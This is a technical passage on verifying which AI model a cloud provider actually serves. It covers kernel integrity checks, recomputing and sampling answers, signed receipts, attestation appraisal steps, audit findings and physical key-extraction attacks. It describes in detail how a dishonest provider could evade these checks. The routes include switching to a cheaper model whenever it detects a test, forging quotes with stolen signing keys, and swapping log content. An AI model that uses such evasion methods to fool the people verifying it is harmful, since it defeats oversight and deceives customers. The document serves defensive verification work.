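The GPU accepts whatever the guest sends, so the guest's kernel has to stay sound after boot. LKIM, the tool that took most of the attestation time in Thomas and colleagues' email system, checks whether it has. LKIM checks properties that should always hold, because much of the kernel's memory changes constantly in normal use and its hash can't be compared with one reference value. For example, the table of system calls, which tells the kernel what code to run when a program asks it to open or read a file, should point to the kernel's own functions. LKIM also examines other such pointers, important data structures and the code that the kernel has loaded.

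The method's designers don't need to predict how an attacker will get in, because an attacker who wants to stay in control has to make a lasting change to the kernel. Thomas and colleagues argue that there are relatively few places to make one. For instance, a kernel that gives the agent and the loader different files might have a redirected pointer in its file-reading code.

The current version of LKIM depends on the kernel it inspects because it gets its information through eBPF programs running inside that kernel. A rootkit that recognised LKIM's queries could return the original pointer and go on using the altered one. Older versions avoided this problem by running in a separate virtual machine under the Xen hypervisor and reading the kernel's memory from outside. Thomas and colleagues say that few people now run Linux that way, and they recommend a new version for a more widely used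 hypervisor.

Their SEV-SNP sketch would restore the separation inside one guest by running LKIM and the kernel at different privilege levels. Every page of memory has separate permissions for each level. A virtual processor can read or write a page only if both its own page tables (the maps it uses to find memory) and its privilege level allow it. LKIM would have its own virtual processor and could read the system-call table directly instead of relying on the kernel for a copy.

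Keeping the kernel out of LKIM's memory may be harder. Software at level 0 would do this through the page tables, but Linux normally edits its own page tables, so the level-0 software would have to control those edits. The sketch doesn't include a way to do that.

Even a perfect check of the kernel can miss a change to the model. If LKIM runs every 15 seconds, an attacker could corrupt the kernel just after one check, use it to add a 500 MB adapter to the model, and then repair the kernel. Loading the adapter takes half a second at the example's speed, so the next check may find nothing wrong, although the model's behaviour has permanently changed. An attacker who takes over the inference server through a bug may not need to change the kernel, and in the email system LKIM does not inspect other programs' memory.

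In one test, Thomas and colleagues replaced the SELinux policy while the kernel was corrupt, and a program detected the change by measuring the policy again. The equivalent here would be to hash the weights again in GPU memory. The result would not usually match w_A, because loaders often split, reorder or convert the numbers. The guest could instead record a digest of the weights in GPU memory right after loading and compare later digests with it. This would reveal a later change, provided that the driver returned the GPU's real contents, but not whether the server had loaded B from the start.

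### Recomputing the model's answers

A customer who has a copy of model A can test the answers without relying on the provider's software. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the server always picks the most probable one, the customer can check an answer like this:

1. Take the prompt and the server's answer.
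2. At each position, give model A the prompt and the server's answer up to that point, and note which token A considers most probable.
3. Count the positions where the server chose a different token.

The second step uses the server's text because, if A generated its own answer, one different token early on could change every token after it. Using the server's text also lets A process the whole answer in a single pass, which is faster than generating it.

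An honest server will not always score zero. GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding errors can change which of two nearly equal tokens comes out ahead. The customer therefore needs a threshold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an honest server differs from the customer's copy at 0.5% of positions, a compressed version of A at 1%, and the smaller model B at 5%. If positions are independent, the chances of an alarm are:

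| What the server runs | 200 tokens, alarm at 5 differences | 10,000 tokens, alarm at 75 differences |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| Compressed A | 5% | Over 99% |
| Model B | 97% | Almost 100% |

A short test finds the smaller model but nearly always misses the compressed one. A provider that wants to save money might well choose compression, so the customer has to check many answers. Even then, counting differences can't detect a substitute whose answers differ from A's no more often than an honest server's do.

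Most services add some randomness when they pick tokens, so the customer needs either the random seed and the exact sampling method, or more data to compare whole distributions of answers. The test also requires the weights, so if the model is secret, an auditor the owner trusts has to run it.

*TOPLOC* (2025) compares the model's internal numbers instead of its choice of words. For every 32 tokens the model writes, the server takes the 128 largest values from the final layer's activations, the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities, and encodes them as a polynomial with 128 coefficients. A verifier later runs the same model on the same text and checks whether the largest values are in the same positions and how far they differ from the stored ones. The thresholds allow for small differences between GPUs.

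*TOPLOC* tests pairs of models, one that generates the text and one used to check it, and some pairs differ only in the number format of their weights. Activations are useful for detecting such small substitutions because two versions of a model can output the same word even when their activations differ.

The stored evidence is also small. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token in its final layer. At two bytes each, storing all of them for 32 tokens would take

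32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

If each coefficient also takes two bytes, the polynomial needs 256 bytes, about a thousandth as much. By the paper's own comparison, the method uses far less memory than two earlier ones, zkLLM and SVIP. It also works on any model without preparation, while SVIP requires training a separate detection model.

The evidence shows that model A processed the text, but A may not have written it. A provider could generate the answer with model B, run A over the finished text in one pass, and store A's activations. The provider would still have to keep A available, which reduces its savings, but one pass over an existing text takes less compute than generating it token by token. To catch this, the verifier should also check that A would have chosen those tokens.

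### Receipts for individual answers

A guest can also sign a receipt for each answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a system that does so on an Intel TDX machine with one H100. Its receipt has the form

Sign(H(p, s_in, s_M, y), n)

where H is a hash function, p is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), y is the answer and n is the verifier's random number. The other two values are signed statements that the guest made earlier. One contains the digest of the customer's input, and the other the digest of the model's weights. Changing any of these values would invalidate the receipt.

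The receipts add little running time because the guest hashes the weights only once. Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with about seven to nine billion parameters, while a single answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, so hashing the weights again for every answer would be impractical. In one application, where several parties question a private document, measuring and signing with a hardware quote each time added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Signing instead with a key inside the guest, which the hardware attests once, reduced the added time to between 0.003% and 0.005%.

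The guest can cover several customers with one signature by hashing each customer's request and answer, combining the hashes in a tree and signing only the top hash. With four customers, each receives two other hashes and combines them with their own to recompute the top hash, without seeing anyone else's data.

According to the paper, a receipt certifies that the committed model produced the answer, but that conclusion depends on the guest's software. After each answer, a measurement script hashes the input and output and signs them together with the digest from startup. The signature doesn't prove that the weights behind that digest produced the answer y. If the server runs model B, the script can still sign B's answer together with the startup digest w_A, and the signature will be valid. Receipts therefore have every weakness of the original measurement. For example, a replaced agent could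 have reported a false digest, the kernel could be corrupt, or the loader could have used other bytes. Receipts also don't detect later changes to the weights, because every receipt reuses the startup digest.

If a router or another machine between the guest and the customer alters an answer, the answer no longer matches its receipt. The provider also can't deny that its guest gave a particular answer. Both benefits depend on the signing key staying secret.

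### A server that behaves only when tested

A dishonest server can keep both models loaded and use A whenever it suspects a test. Thomas and colleagues exclude a similar adversary, one that times its corruption to the attestation, because they assume that corrupting a running system takes skill and time. Switching between two loaded models takes neither, since the server only has to choose one for each request.

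Recomputation works well against a server that can't recognise tests. Suppose the server sends a share f of its ordinary requests to B, and that the customer can always tell B's answers from A's. If the server recognises a share r of the tests and answers those with A, the chance of catching it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

If f = 5% and the server recognises none of the tests, 59 tests give the customer a 95% chance of detection. If the server recognises 90% of the tests, the customer needs 598 for the same chance. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough.

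Recognition may be easy. Test prompts might come from a known auditor's account, repeat a public set of questions, or arrive just after a request for a quote. The customer can remove these clues by choosing what to test only after the server has answered:

1. The server answers ordinary requests and returns a signed receipt with each answer.
2. The customer picks some of those answers at random.
3. The customer recomputes them with model A.

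The server then has to choose a model before anyone knows which answers the customer will check. The receipt is useful even if the guest's software is untrustworthy, because it commits the provider to a particular prompt, answer and model digest. If recomputation shows that A would not have produced the answer, the customer can show the contradiction to others.

For this purpose the receipt should also cover the random seed and the settings for picking tokens, which the formula above omits. Otherwise, a provider could explain away a suspicious answer by claiming afterwards that it had used different settings. A customer without the hardware to run a 140 GB model would have to give its prompts to an auditor, who could keep the prompts private by running the test inside another confidential VM.

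## How a verifier judges the whole chain

Few customers have the hardware to rerun a 140 GB model and test its answers. The rest depend on a verifier that checks the attestation report and the event log before any prompt leaves the customer's computer. In the running example, it would work through these steps:

1. Check the hardware. Verify the signature on the quote and the certificates behind it, and require a recent patch level.
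2. Check the connection. The quote must contain the random number that the verifier has just sent and the digest of the key at the other end of the connection.
3. Compare MRTD and the boot registers with reference values for this exact image and type of machine.
4. Replay the log and compare the result with RTMR[3].
5. Identify the agent and its settings from the boot values and the log.
6. Confirm from the agent's source code what it measures and when. It should hash the same copy that the server loads, and extend the register before loading starts.
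7. Read the weight digest and compare it with the published digest of model A.
8. Account for every other entry in the log.

If any step fails, the verifier stops and sends nothing.

Step 6 requires a person to read source code, but only once per release. The verifier can then store the approved release's digests as reference values, and a program can do the remaining checks at every connection. Intel's appraisal software divides the work in a similar way, with one policy for the platform and another for the guest.

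The verifier should also run somewhere the provider doesn't control. Phala tells users to run every check outside the guest, but the example code in its guide sends the quote to Phala's own web service for the signature check. A customer who doesn't want to trust Phala can instead use the local tool that the guide mentions.

### Signature and patch level

A valid signature from a processor with a known flaw is weak evidence, so the verifier's first step includes checking the patch level. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a firmware flaw in some recent processors that lets a host administrator compromise a guest's integrity. AMD fixes such flaws with new firmware, and the verifier has to know whether the host has installed it.

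The WhatsApp audit found a mistake in this check, TOB-WAPI-8, which Hess and colleagues rated as high severity. An AMD machine's patch level appears both in the attestation report, where the security processor's own firmware writes it, and in the certificate that AMD issues for the key that signed the report. WhatsApp's client read the patch level in the report but never compared it with the one in the certificate, so compromised old firmware could have reported the latest version's patch level.

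The certificate is reliable because AMD gives each firmware version a different signing key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how the processor derives these keys. Simplified to a single layer of firmware, with versions numbered from 0 to 255, the derivation starts from a secret in the chip and hashes it repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = the chip's root secret

s_{v−1} = H(s_v)

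Firmware at version v receives s_v and derives its signing key from it. An attacker who takes over version 3 can compute s₂, s₁ and s₀ by hashing, but would have to reverse the hash function to get s₈. The attacker therefore can't sign with the key that AMD certified for version 8.

Meta added a check of the certificate's patch levels to every attested connection. According to Trail of Bits, the client then enforces minimum levels written into its source code.

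This protection depends on keeping the root secret s₂₅₅ private, since anyone who has it can compute the key for every version. Shen and Qin's software-only attack, described earlier, extracted this secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors (EPYC Milan), so the certificate check that Meta adopted would not detect reports forged with it.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier one that uses a known flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the earlier one a legacy attack, mitigated in 2021 and impossible on modern firmware. That mitigation is little help to a verifier, because Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the host and can reinstall old firmware, and the forged report would still show the newest version. A verifier would be safer refusing this generation of processor, or accepting only chips that a trusted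 organisation is known to hold.

### Freshness and the connection

TOB-WAPI-7, another high-severity finding, concerned the second step. WhatsApp's guests tied the report to their public key by putting the key's digest in the report's 64-byte field. But the field contained nothing from the client, so the same report was valid for any number of connections. An attacker who broke into one guest once could copy its private key and report, then impersonate the guest indefinitely from an ordinary computer. The break-in could also have happened outside Meta's premises, because an engineer could have bought a processor, run the genuine WhatsApp image on it and attacked it at leisure.

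Meta now includes a random number from the client's connection request in each report, and the client rejects a report without the matching number.

zkSecurity points out that the key's digest is vital too. Without it, an attacker could forward the random number to a genuine guest and present the fresh quote with its own key. The field therefore has to cover both values, for instance as

SHA-384(n ‖ K)

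where n is the customer's random number and K is the guest's public key. Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the whole opening exchange of the connection, which ties the report to that one session.

A long-lived connection needs more than one check. Tinfoil's router rechecks each model's guest periodically and whenever the guest's connection key changes.

### Replaying the log

The replay starts from a known value (48 zero bytes for RTMR3 in Phala's guide) and must end at the register's value in the quote. If it doesn't, the verifier can't rely on any of the log.

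Replaying the log checks its digests but not the event content recorded with them. In dstack, each digest is the hash of an event, and the log also contains the event's content, such as the compose-hash. In Phala's guide, the verifier reads the compose-hash from that content and replays the digests separately, but the guide doesn't list a step that hashes the content to confirm that it matches its digest. Without that step, a dishonest provider could replace the readable compose-hash without changing any digest. The replay would still succeed, and the verifier would approve a configuration that the guest never used.

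Step 8 requires a complete list of the entries an honest machine produces. For dstack, Phala's guide lists three boot events in RTMR3, while zkSecurity's audit lists five before the guest requests its keys and another when setup ends. A verifier built from the shorter list would find unexplained entries on an honest machine. Its developer might then make it ignore unknown entries, which would defeat the purpose of the step.

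### Why the weight digest comes last

A program that runs all eight checks and requires every one to succeed reaches the same decision in any order. The order matters because w_A has no fixed meaning as evidence until the verifier knows which software recorded it. Bayes' rule shows this, with the odds being those that the server loaded A rather than B:

odds after seeing w_A = odds before × P(w_A | A loaded) / P(w_A | B loaded)

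Suppose the customer starts with even odds that the program loaded model A rather than model B. A dishonest program records w_A with probability 1 whichever model it loads, so the odds stay even. A program that the verifier has examined records w_A if it loads A, and almost never if it loads B. If the customer puts the chance that it records w_A after loading B at 1%, to allow for an undetected corruption, the odds rise to 100 to 1 in favor of A.

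The earlier steps determine which of these calculations applies, so if any of those steps fails, the verifier should report that the model is unknown. A message such as "model A, with a warning about the kernel" would be misleading, because the digest gives almost no information about the model when the kernel is unknown.

### Three sets of evidence

Suppose the provider keeps its agent on a dm-verity disk, so the boot values cover the agent. A measured start-up program records c, the digest of a settings file that the agent and the server share. The agent then records the weights. The verifier receives three sets of evidence on different days. Each set has a valid signature, a current patch level, the right random number and the right key, and its log replays correctly.

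| Evidence | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD, RTMR[0] and RTMR[1] | Known | Known | Known |
| RTMR[2], kernel and command line | Known | Unknown kernel | Known |
| Entries in RTMR[3] | c, w_A | c, w_A | c, w_A, x |
| Decision | Accept | Reject at step 3 | Reject at step 8 |

The verifier accepts the first set because the boot values identify a kernel and an agent whose source code somebody has checked, c shows that the agent and the server received the same settings, and no entry is left over. The verifier can therefore treat w_A as the digest of the file that the server loaded, and the customer can send a prompt.

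The second set has the same entries in RTMR[3], but the verifier rejects it without considering them. The unknown kernel could have given the agent one file and the server another, or recorded w_A itself. The change may also have an innocent explanation, such as a security update that the provider installed before publishing the new reference value. The verifier doesn't have to decide which is true. It can try again once it has a reference value for the new kernel.

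In the third set, the agent recorded w_A before x appeared, and the software was as expected up to that point, so the verifier can still conclude that the guest hashed model A. But it rejects the set because x might belong to an adapter or to model B, in which case the answers no longer come from A alone.

The provider can resolve this by supplying the data whose digest is x. The verifier hashes the data and compares the result with x. If the data is a routine status message that a measured program writes, the verifier can add x to its list and accept the machine. If the data is a 500 MB adapter, the customer has to decide whether model A with that adapter is acceptable. If the provider can't supply data that matches, the verifier still rejects the machine.

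If the log were c, x, w_A instead, the verifier could not even conclude that the guest had hashed model A, because it can't trust anything after an unrecognised entry.

### Where reference values come from

The first set passed because the verifier had reference values for the kernel and the rest of the guest image. If the provider just sent the customer a list of good digests, a dishonest provider could include the digest of a malicious image. The customer therefore needs a way to connect each digest to source code that people can read.

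With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get the same bytes, and therefore the same digest. The customer doesn't have to trust whoever built the original. However, the build must not depend on anything that varies between computers, such as the date or the compiler version.

A signed build record requires less effort but more trust. A build service compiles the code and signs a statement that a particular version of the source produced a particular digest. Phala and Tinfoil both run their builds on the code-hosting site GitHub and use Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Tinfoil's client software fetches the signed record, checks it and compares the expected measurements with those in the attestation report. The customer relies on GitHub to have run the build honestly. Tinfoil says its guest image is reproducible byte for byte, so a customer can check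 the record by rebuilding the image.

A public, append-only log makes the records visible to everyone. A provider that wanted to give one customer a special image would have to publish that image's digest where others might notice it. The log doesn't show whether an image is safe, so somebody still has to examine the image behind each digest.

TOB-WAPI-18 shows how hard that can be without a reproducible build. Meta planned to publish its guest images in compiled form, but outsiders could not rebuild them from source, and Hess and colleagues note that changing one instruction could add a backdoor. At the time, somebody compiled the start-up firmware by hand, and the build process fetched it from internal storage. In the auditors' example, an engineer replaces the firmware with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of each boot file's digest instead of all 32. Finding a malicious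 file that matches 4 bytes takes about

2³² ≈ 4.3 billion

attempts, which is feasible, while matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶. The altered firmware behaves normally in tests. Meta approves its launch measurement as part of a legitimate update and publishes it in the log, so every later comparison succeeds.

Meta partly resolved this issue by introducing automated builds with records of where each component came from, and by moving to vLLM, which let outsiders read more of the source code. It told the auditors it was working towards greater reproducibility. Hess and colleagues concluded that unaffiliated reviewers still could not get full assurance from the source code alone.

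The verifier also has to read the right log and reject old entries. WhatsApp's client didn't check which of Meta's logs a record came from, so an engineer could have used an unmonitored test log (TOB-WAPI-20). It also accepted records of any age, so Meta could have gone back to an image with a known vulnerability (TOB-WAPI-21). Meta fixed both problems. The client now accepts records only from a set of trusted logs, and records for guest images expire after three weeks.

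### Physical attacks on the hardware

All eight steps assume that only genuine, intact hardware can produce a valid quote. Two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, show that someone with physical access to a server can break this assumption by attaching a device to its memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the attacks expose the contents of protected memory, including, on Intel machines, the key that signs quotes.

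In TEE.fail, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted signing keys from fully patched Intel machines. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a GPU workload outside the hardware's protection. On AMD machines, Shen and Qin report, TEE.fail bypasses a recent feature that hides encrypted memory from the host, and this can expose a guest's secrets. If those include the guest's connection key, the attacker can answer customers in the guest's place.

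In the running example, the provider could therefore buy its own TDX machine and extract the signing key. It could then sign a quote with the expected boot values, a register value that matches c and w_A, the customer's random number and a connection key of its choice, all without running a measuring agent. Every step of the appraisal would succeed, and the provider could answer with model B.

The vendors don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD will provide no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. Sakurai argues that a fix would require new memory-encryption hardware and is not realistic in the near term. However, AMD has sometimes mitigated attacks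 outside its stated scope. In December 2025, it released firmware mitigations for a different attack that needs physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

### Checking who holds the machine

Because these attacks need physical access, a verifier can reduce the risk by accepting only machines in the custody of an organisation it trusts. An ordinary attestation report doesn't identify the machine's owner. In Sakurai's design, the organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors, containing the chip's unique identifier. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. On a TDX machine, this added 5.2 milliseconds to verification.

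A key stolen from the provider's own machine would fail this check because Intel's certificate ties the key to a chip that the cloud company never endorsed. Hess and colleagues warn that on AMD machines the verifier must take the identifier from AMD's certificate, not from the report, because someone with a stolen key can write any identifier into a report.

The WhatsApp audit had raised the same problem in its finding TOB-WAPI-10. Signing keys from compromised AMD chips were already freely available online, and WhatsApp's client accepted a report from any genuine chip. Meta began recording the identifiers of its machines and publishing digests of their certificates in a public log. The auditors considered the issue only partly resolved, because outsiders can't tell whether a chip listed in the log has been compromised.

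Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors, using a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). AMD lets a cloud company use a signing key that identifies the company instead of the chip. Sakurai counts this as a defence against physical attacks, but Hess and colleagues advise against it because one compromised processor could leak the company's key. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes a third approach, which combines the chip maker's evidence with separate evidence from the data-centre operator.

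All of these schemes rely on the machines' owner to guard them. They suit the running example, where the provider rents from a cloud company and can't open the server. If the provider ran its own data centre, it would be endorsing its own hardware, which would give the customer no added assurance. Recomputing a sample of answers would still help, because a forged quote doesn't change what model B writes.
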